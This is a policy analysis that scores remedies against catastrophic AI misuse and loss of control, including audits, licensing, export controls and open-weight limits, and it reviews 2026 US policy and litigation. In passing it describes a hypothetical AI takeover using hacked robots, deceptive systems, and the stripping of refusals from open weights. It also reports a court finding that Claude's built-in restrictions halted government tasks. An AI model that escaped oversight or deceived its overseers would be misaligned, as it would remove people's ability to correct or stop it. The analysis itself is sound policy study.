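An analyst can avoid both mistakes by estimating the benefit and harm of each remedy separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a danger has an expected loss of 1,000 units. Licensing would remove 400 of them but do 500 units of harm, a net loss of 100. Outside audits would remove 60 and do 10 units of harm, a net gain of 50. A critic who looks only at licensing would conclude that nothing is worth doing and miss the net gain from audits. An enthusiast who assumes that audits work as well as licensing would expect them to remove 400 units, when they would leave 940 in place.

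Remedies can also overlap. If auditors already catch some of the faults that a licensing office would catch, licensing should get credit only for the rest.

### Seven remedies, from mild to severe

The table covers the main remedies for catastrophic misuse and for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction.

| Remedy | What it involves | Against catastrophic misuse | Against loss of control |
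|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers report test results and accidents | Defenders learn what attackers may soon be able to do | Outsiders see early signs of disobedient systems |
| Voluntary testing | Developers let officials or experts test a model before release | Testers can find dangerous abilities while few people have the model | Testers may arrive too late if a system escapes during training |
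| Outside audits | An independent auditor checks a company's safety controls | Auditors check the safeguards against harmful requests | Auditors check how the company monitors its own systems |
| Export controls | Sellers need permission to ship advanced chips to some buyers | Little help once a dangerous model runs on ordinary hardware | Fewer groups can train the largest models |
| Licensing | Developers need permission to build or release a model | Officials can keep a dangerous model off the market, though criminals may ignore them | Helps most if developers need the licence before training |
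| Bans on open weights | Developers may not publish the weights of some or all models | Attackers cannot download a copy and strip out its safeguards | Fewer copies run beyond anyone's reach, but the developer's own copy remains |
| A halt to development | Nobody trains more capable models | No new dangerous abilities, but existing ones remain | No more capable systems for as long as the halt holds |

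The order is rough, because a licence that every applicant receives within a day restricts developers less than an audit that holds up a release for months. The halt has active supporters. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Where US policy stands

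US federal policy is near the mild end of the list. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme. Developers can ask whether a model's hacking abilities meet the threshold for a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency sets using classified tests. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

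The order adds that nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, though Congress could still pass a licensing law. The classified tests cover only hacking, so they don't check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September, covers more dangers. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

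- internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Companies and officials met on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

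The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so it gives the government no new legal power over a company that misses a date. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Two sets of binding rules go further. The federal government restricts exports of advanced chips, and New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A bipartisan federal draft would temporarily override some state AI laws.

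A critic who weighs the harms of licensing against the danger of catastrophic misuse is therefore assessing a measure that the federal government has not adopted. But it is too early to say that the accord provides much protection, because some of its auditors may not yet have started work.

Export controls are also hard to score. Helen Toner said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that there was very little agreement on what the controls are for. An analyst cannot estimate how much they reduce a danger before deciding whether they are meant to stop terrorists, slow China or limit the number of frontier developers.

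### The case against "extraordinary" intervention

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises "AI as Normal Technology" as one of the wisest pieces on the subject, then asks whether it is wrong. He accepts that AI's economic effects have so far looked normal. He worries more about the dangers, because models develop new abilities that even their developers did not foresee. He thinks this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep products off the market when they are too dangerous.

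Unforeseen abilities are a strong reason to test models before release. They are a reason to block a release only when tests find something dangerous or when nobody can test well enough to tell. Thompson's argument therefore supports a power to block particular models more clearly than it supports a general system of permits.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied later in May 2026, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They begin by separating their argument about the economy from their argument about misuse. They forecast slow economic change because firms take years to reorganise. Attackers do not have to wait for that, so Kapoor and Narayanan base their confidence about misuse on the balance between attack and defence and on how well society prepares. Slow growth and low unemployment are therefore not evidence that misuse is a small danger.

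They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three features:

- It restricts people because of harms that they might cause or enable, before anyone has demonstrated those harms.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

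The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be, and it should be even stronger if a less restrictive measure would address the same risk.

These tests mostly assess whether a restriction is legitimate and only partly measure how much harm it does. A licensing law that Congress debated for a year would not bypass normal government, but it could restrict developers as much as an emergency decree. Any measure against an unprecedented catastrophe would also have difficulty passing the test about undemonstrated harm, because regulators can't wait for human extinction to demonstrate the danger.

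The essay's practical objection is that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons controls have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and they have also needed inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such chokepoint for AI, which is one reason they expect nonproliferation to gain so little time.

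"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that keeping models scarce is a brittle defence. It can fail all at once when someone leaks a model's weights or an adversary trains its own, and a government that relied on it may have neglected the defences that would still work. Scarcity also leaves safety research to a few companies, because only their staff have deep access to the models.

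Chips are the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares them with nuclear enrichment technology, since few actors have enough chips to build advanced models, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the supply. But it adds that nuclear controls rely on a sharp line between civil and military programmes, which AI lacks. A chip that trains a medical model can also train a hacking model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that nuclear-style safeguards are no longer enough, because terrorists can run capable models on local hardware where nobody can monitor them.

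### Does one restriction lead to the next?

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that a government that tries to keep AI scarce will have to restrict more and more. As dangerous abilities spread, it would need to limit open-weight models, then restrict access to paid services, and then license each release. Other technologies would later raise the same fears, so the powers would become permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would accept limits on researchers' freedom to move between countries.

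This slippery-slope argument counts the harm of later steps, which nobody has yet proposed, against the first step. Such an argument can be sound if something makes the later steps more likely. The aim of denying terrorists an ability forever might do that, because if the ability becomes cheaper to acquire every year, officials have to watch more people every year. The argument is much weaker against a government that wants only a few months' delay, because that government can stop when the delay ends.

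The historical cases differ in whether the remedy was cut back. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet, but Congress passed a narrower version. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and sought a back door into private messages, but courts and later officials undid the restrictions. By contrast, terrorism with dynamite helped bring about lasting surveillance by the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

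Recent AI policy has not become steadily stricter either. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the June order asked companies for 90 days of early access, three times as long as the final version did. According to PBS, Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he did not want to endanger the US lead in AI. The September accord added voluntary audits, which the June order had not included. These events cover only a few months under a president who dislikes new AI rules, and a deadly attack could quickly change the politics.

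An analyst can give the slope a price instead of accepting or dismissing it:

Escalation cost = increase in the chance of the strict measure × net harm of the strict measure

In the earlier example, audits had a net gain of 50 units and licensing a net loss of 100. Suppose the two do not overlap, and adopting audits raises the chance of licensing from 10 to 12 per cent. The expected loss from escalation is 2 per cent of 100, or 2 units, which reduces the net gain from audits to 48. Audits would stop being worthwhile only if they raised the chance of licensing by at least 50 percentage points.

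The increase could be negative. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures later. If they are right, a mild measure that prevents a disaster also prevents the crackdown that would have followed it.

### The case for keeping some abilities scarce

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for nonproliferation. They would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic. If the harm would stay local, they consider the matter open to debate.

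They argue that attackers have the advantage in two areas. An engineered pathogen copies itself, while a vaccine or treatment takes a long time to develop. Power grids and water systems often run old software that operators cannot easily update, so known flaws can stay open for years, and an attacker needs to find only one.

The paper proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each shipment, inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyer said, and the chips could switch themselves off if someone moved them to the wrong country. States would agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies would verify the identity of customers seeking access to dangerous biological knowledge, and governments would have to test the safeguards.

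But they prefer not to license AI models, arguing that good safety practice can change every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly liable when someone used its model to do great harm. They also reject a voluntary halt, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and no country could check that the others had stopped. A critic who weighs the harms of model licensing against the danger of catastrophic misuse is therefore judging a remedy that these leading advocates of nonproliferation avoid.

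Kapoor and Narayanan reply with the history of cybersecurity. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. The transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down major websites. To prepare for AI-assisted attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would use AI to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and pay experts who report flaws in a wider range of systems.

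This example is strongest for software whose makers update it often. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such software can be resilient. Both sides regard power grids as poorly defended and disagree mainly about whether operators can repair them before attackers have the tools.

For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, use AI to assess new compounds and ask trusted experts to try to get past the defences. These measures all act before an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues' point about self-copying pathogens concerns what happens afterwards, so both arguments can be right. The main question is how often a determined group would get past the screening. An average success rate is a poor guide here, because a single failure could start a pandemic.

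Resilience has drawbacks too. Kapoor and Narayanan write that it imposes no costs on AI companies, but taxpayers and hospitals would pay for much of it, and laboratories would face more checks on what they buy. It also depends on legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations acting together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at such coordination, and in May they could find no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support. The June order made a start with a clearinghouse for software flaws and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. An analyst should score the resilience that governments are likely to deliver, which may be much less than they could deliver.

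### Using the delay

Toner takes a middle position in her 2025 essay answering Hendrycks and colleagues. She divides policies by what they try to control. A frontier target is the most advanced AI at any moment, which takes enormous numbers of chips to train. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. The first developer may pay a great deal to reach it, but the cost then falls quickly, and within a couple of years a model with the same ability may run on a gaming computer.

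Hendrycks and colleagues argue for chip controls by citing a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard tests. The correlation is a reason to think controls can limit who reaches the frontier, but it does not show that they can keep an old ability scarce as training becomes more efficient. Toner illustrates this problem by imagining that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

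Toner still sees a role for governments. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its general spread. During that time, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. They might stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, improve disease monitoring and plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack. In 2025, Toner thought this buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

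Developers can lengthen the interval by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner supports both. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues also present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. They expect these controls to become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

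On this view, resilience and nonproliferation often complement each other, so analysts need not choose between them. A six-month delay prevents some attacks during those months, but any lasting benefit depends on what defenders do with the time. If hospitals and utilities would do nothing, the delay loses most of its value. An analyst should therefore score a short delay together with the preparations that would accompany it.

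Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want only such a delay and fear an AI takeover more than terrorism, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Critics then attack a permanent system of control that those advocates never wanted. She concedes that her approach could fail if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

### Resilience against a misaligned superintelligence

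Toner limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would work against such machines. For that danger, she finds some of Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals more promising, including chip controls, because the aim would be to limit the number of frontier projects.

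Some resilience measures would still help. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one scenario in which an AI hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread bioweapons. Secure robots and good defences against disease would make that harder. Early warning systems and protected whistleblowers could also reveal a dangerous system while people can still switch it off.

Resilience includes the ability to recover, but people may get no chance to recover from a system that has outwitted them. Unlike a flu virus, a superintelligence might study a country's defences and attack the weakest. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and they expect engineers to detect deceptive systems with the help of other AI. If they are wrong, defences built against human attackers may remove only a small share of the danger.

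In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort resilience measures by whether they might make a superintelligence harder to control. They expect three groups to help whatever happens: protecting institutions such as a free press, building technical expertise in government, and preparing specific defences and warnings. They concede that a fourth group might make control harder. It includes open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, and several competing regulators instead of one.

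Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, which the table omits because states would apply it to their rivals and not to their own developers. They expect countries to deter a reckless race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme with strikes on data centres. These threats could slow a dangerous project while leaving domestic developers free of any licensing law, but their countervailing risk is war between nuclear powers.

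Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth group of measures cautiously for now, while staying ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government can reverse most of these measures, for example by merging its regulators or ending a subsidy. But nobody can recall the weights of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so an analyst should score open releases separately from other resilience measures.

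## Estimating the harms of licensing AI models

The harm from licensing depends heavily on its details. A scheme that covers only the largest developers and lets courts overturn refusals would do far less harm than one that lets officials refuse anyone a licence without giving reasons. An analyst therefore has to choose a specific design before estimating its harms.

### How a licence would work

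The white paper that Howard attacked, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Anderljung and colleagues, describes licences at two stages. A deployment licence would work like approval for a new medicine. The developer would have to show that the model met safety standards before releasing it widely, and keep meeting them afterwards. A development licence would be required earlier, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use new models internally. To get one, a developer might have to secure its models against theft and assess the risks before each new training run.

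Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the riskiest AI, where evidence points to large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. In 2023, they thought that licensing existing systems could burden developers too much.

Two bills in Congress include parts of this design. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers to take part in government testing. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House, which would license the auditors instead of the models.

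| Step | Anderljung and colleagues | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Potential for large-scale harm | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | Computing power, plus the developer's revenue and spending |
| Application | Developer applies before wide release, and perhaps before training | Developer joins a testing programme at the Department of Energy | Developer hires an auditor that the Commerce Department has licensed |
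| Evidence | Proof that the model meets safety standards | Code, training data, weights and other material on request | Unredacted records, with a report at least every six months |
| Decision | Regulator grants or refuses a licence | No pass or fail | Auditor judges the safeguards and recommends corrections |
| Revocation | Regulator withdraws the licence | Developers that stop cooperating may not release models | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |

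Under the Senate bill, a developer could release a model that performed terribly in the tests, as long as it had given the department everything requested. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. Officials' power would come from deciding what to request and who had complied. The bill also gives the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, so it could lead to a fuller licence later.

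Licensing also requires tests that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible. They warned that a proposal may not match the harm it is meant to prevent, and that goals such as safety and competition can conflict. If regulators can't judge the evidence, developers still spend money and time on licensing, but it prevents little harm. In the formula for actions, this makes the reduction in expected loss smaller.

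### Compliance costs and competition

Some of the cost of a licence is the same for every applicant. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing an application costs $20 million. That is 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget, but 20 per cent of a $100 million budget. A small developer may give up or sell itself to a larger one.

The best-known evidence that a technology law can increase market concentration comes from privacy regulation. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began enforcing in May 2018. They tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after enforcement began, sites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep large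 suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent.

The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. A critic of licensing who cites the 17 per cent figure should also mention how long the change lasted.

GDPR also differs from a licensing law because it did not require suppliers to get permission before they could operate. The study measured which suppliers websites chose rather than how many new companies gave up, so it gives no direct estimate of how many developers a licence would deter. It does suggest that customers turn to large, familiar suppliers when a law makes a purchase legally risky. Something similar could happen if hospitals and banks trusted only AI developers with a long record of holding licences.

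One reply is that the AI market is highly concentrated even without licensing. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88 per cent of US companies' use of AI models through paid interfaces. The paper's author works for Reflection, a company that signed an open letter defending open weights. The estimate also leaves out consumers and other countries.

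Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. If the three providers split their 88 per cent equally, they score about 2,580, and any unequal split scores higher. The merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies adopted in 2023 treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

This high score shows that licensing did not cause most of the concentration, so an analyst should not count all of it as a harm of licensing. But further concentration could still be harmful. Under the same guidelines, a merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is presumptively illegal. A rise of 17 per cent from 2,580 would add about 440 points. Nobody knows whether licensing would have that large an effect, but because the market is already concentrated, even a small increase should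 be taken seriously.

### Sparing small developers

Another reply is that a high threshold would exempt small developers. The House bill reserves its heaviest duties, including using a licensed auditor, for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Lighter duties begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a new company with little revenue would escape these duties however much it spent. A fixed cost of $20 million would be trivial for the companies that need an auditor.

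The bill lets officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This partly answers the slippery-slope argument, because officials who wanted to cover smaller companies would need Congress to change the law.

The Senate bill has no exemption based on a developer's size. Its computing threshold would exclude most small developers at first, but more of them could afford to cross it as chips get cheaper. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

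Exemptions also reduce the benefit of a licence. A small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would fall below the House bill's thresholds, and so might a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. An analyst who credits a licence with sparing small developers should not also credit it with catching their models. Exempting these developers loses little of the benefit if most of the danger comes from a few giant companies, but a great deal if it comes from copies and imitations a year or two later.

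Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments could pay part of smaller developers' compliance costs. The subsidy would keep those developers within the licensing system but would not shorten a long wait for a decision.

### Incumbents and the rules

Large developers may also gain by influencing the standards. They know more about their models than any regulator does, and they can afford to send experts to every consultation. A standard that requires the methods they already use costs them nothing and forces competitors to change. An agency with few experts of its own may accept the industry's advice even if no one is bribed.

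Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and write that its designers should actively combat this. Their suggestions include involving independent experts, bringing a wide range of interest groups into rulemaking, reviewing the rules regularly, and making former regulators wait before they can work for the companies they regulated.

In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Djankov and colleagues counted the steps needed to start a business in 85 countries. Countries with more steps had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but their goods were no better. This fits the theory that permits mainly benefit officials and established firms. The evidence is limited because it is a correlation between countries, and because the permits were for ordinary businesses, which rarely threaten thousands of lives.

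A licence can give the public false confidence if the regulator relies too heavily on the company it is checking. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people in total, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down.

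AI companies already take positions on rules that would affect their competitors. Masnick (2026), writing for Techdirt, described an open letter in July against limits on open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which Masnick calls the three leading frontier labs, did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed days later, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic has not released an open-weight model, so limits on them could help it commercially. But a company that sincerely feared misuse might take the same position, so we cannot infer Anthropic's motive from its commercial interest alone.

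The House bill would reduce some of this influence by requiring auditors to show they are independent of the AI industry. Developers would still choose and hire their auditors, who might worry about losing a valuable client. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of an auditor that approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had spotted the problem and recommended a fix. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, would also report every year on the auditors' independence and on barriers to new auditors. These reports could provide the evidence about capture that is missing today.

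### Officials with a permit to withhold

Requiring a licence to release a model would give officials leverage over AI companies. They could delay a company's licence until the company stopped criticising the government, or approve a rival's model first. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows how much pressure officials can apply even without a licensing law.

According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and soon afterwards Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk, as MeriTalk reported. Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the department had used two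 statutes.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage.

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that the two sides had disputed whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The vote was 2–1, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain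 risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

Law360 reported that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

If Lin is right, the episode is a clear case of officials punishing a developer's speech, but if the appeals court is right, it looks more like a customer rejecting a product that might not do what the customer wants. Either way, the government could seriously harm a company without refusing it a licence. In April the appeals court observed that Anthropic had not shown the dispute had chilled its speech. But the response of a rich company that sues the government is weak evidence of how smaller companies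 would react, and those that keep quiet leave no court record.

### Control without a licensing law

Export controls also kept models off the market. The June executive order did not make licensing mandatory, and an article on Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have done so without authority from a statute. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, and Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone, leaving Fable offline for weeks.

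On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes these steps as a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It offers a hypothetical example in which the White House gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election but denies it to the Democrats. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

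In early August, the administration finished its framework for testing new models but did not publish it. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, reaches a similar view. He opposes a licensing agency for AI and expects one to bring regulatory capture and political favouritism, but he argues that informal control may be worse. A statutory agency would have to publish its reasons and allow an appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence that the government had given only verbally. The company also had no published standard for what would make the model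 safe enough.

This weakens one common objection to licensing. Critics usually compare a licence with a free market in which developers release whatever they like. If officials can already block a release informally, the analyst should count only the harm that a licence would add:

Harm from added leverage = expected abuse with the licence − expected abuse without it

Suppose, with invented figures, that officials have a 10 per cent chance each year of abusing their existing powers over developers, and that each abuse does 20 units of harm. The expected harm is 2 units a year. A company refused a licence is shut out of the whole market, so suppose each abuse of licensing does 60 units of harm. With published reasons and quick appeals, the chance of abuse might be 5 per cent, so the expected harm would be 3 units a year, 1 more than under existing powers. With secret standards and no appeal,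 the chance might be 15 per cent, and the expected harm would be 9 units, an increase of 7.

The calculation assumes that the licence replaces the informal powers. If officials keep those powers, the analyst should add the harms of both. The House bill is meant to prevent this by making its emergency orders the only lawful way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would limit further use of export controls on those grounds, but it would probably not have protected Anthropic from the supply chain designation, which was based on a contract dispute. Officials could also avoid the rule by giving another reason for a restriction.

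Even if review stays voluntary, it may become a barrier over time. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, the scholar Stout praised the June order for avoiding a licence but warned that classified tests could favour incumbents and give later administrations leverage.

### Does a licence restrict speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to require permission before someone speaks or publishes. If a model or its output counts as speech, requiring a licence might be a prior restraint, which courts treat with great suspicion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because people cannot read them for ideas as they can source code.

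Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Lawfare, October 2026) that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because courts may take years to decide and the protections would limit abuse even if the courts eventually ruled that weights were not speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave a narrow path for federal limits on open-weight models.

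Older cases about permits show what such protections could be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to prove that a film was unprotected speech, could hold it back only briefly, and had to allow a prompt court decision. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required fewer protections for park event permits because officials did not judge what people would say, but it still required clear standards and a way for applicants to go to court.

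An AI licensing rule about whether a model can break into computer networks looks closer to the park permit, while one about its political answers would look much more like film censorship. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the documents in which developers set out a model's values would raise First Amendment problems. A narrow licence is therefore legally safer, and gives officials fewer excuses for favouritism.

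The House bill's rules for emergency orders include several of these protections. The Commerce Secretary would have to give reasons in writing and show at a hearing that the evidence supported the order. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days and a final one within 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. But until the final order was issued, a developer could ask a court to lift the provisional one only by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. If a court did treat a model as fully protected speech, that delay in court review could be hard to defend.

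### What aviation and medicines can show

Supporters of licensing point to industries where people accept it. In the early 1960s, the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few were American. Requiring evidence before a sale can prevent a disaster that a company would not have prevented itself.

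Congress tightened the FDA's rules for approving new drugs in 1962, and the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the change had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Patients who die waiting for a useful drug are also harder to notice than those injured by a bad one. Slow licensing of AI models could similarly delay medical research or better defences against hackers.

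Medicines are easier to test than AI models. A drug has a known chemical composition, and researchers can compare patients who take it with patients who do not. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, notes this difference and doubts that formal safety tests before release would work for AI, because a model has so many uses and the technology changes so fast. An author on Just Security disagrees, at least about hacking, and considers it a testable ability that regulators could use as the basis for a mandatory review. Both could be right, since a model's skill at hacking is easier to measure than its effect on society. That would favour licensing for a few specific abilities over a general certificate of safety.

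Aviation shows that requiring permission can coexist with rapid technical progress and a very good safety record. The United States requires a special certificate even to test an experimental aircraft, which should reassure people who worry about licensing research. But engineers learned much of what they know about safe aircraft from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine. A regulator might not get a second chance after an AI catastrophe. Boeing and Airbus also make most of the world's large airliners, largely because designing one is enormously expensive, and certification adds to the cost. Frontier AI is also very expensive to develop, so the precedent supports both the safety argument for licensing and the worry about concentration.

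## Estimating the harms of limits on open-weight models

A limit on open weights can be as broad as a ban on publishing any model's weights or as narrow as a safety test for the few most capable models. Every version is a response to the fact that developers cannot take weights back after publishing them.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company can refuse a request or cut off a customer who seems to be planning an attack. If it finds a serious fault, it can switch the model off.

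Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that after a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer and the websites hosting the files can stop new downloads but cannot revoke existing copies. People who have copies can pass them on through file-sharing networks and run the model on their own machines, where the developer does not see what they ask it to do.

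Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with some further training. Some models refuse few such requests to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 a series of hacking and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

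A mistake about a closed model is usually easier to correct than one about an open model, although thieves can steal a closed model's weights and users can trick its safeguards. A government that allows an open release and then finds the model dangerous can only prepare for the consequences, whereas if it delays the release and then finds the model harmless, it can allow it a few months late. This is a good reason to test a model before its weights are published, provided the tests could reveal something important.

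### Measuring marginal risk

The marginal risk of open models is the risk they add to what closed models and older tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it. One of their examples is using AI to search software for security flaws.

1. Describe the threat and the people behind it. The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Attackers already had automatic search tools, some of them free, and they needed to find only one usable flaw.
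3. List the existing defences. Software companies run the same tools on their own products, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot attackers, because defenders make the same requests.
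5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. AI can improve their tools as well, and they have better access to their own systems.
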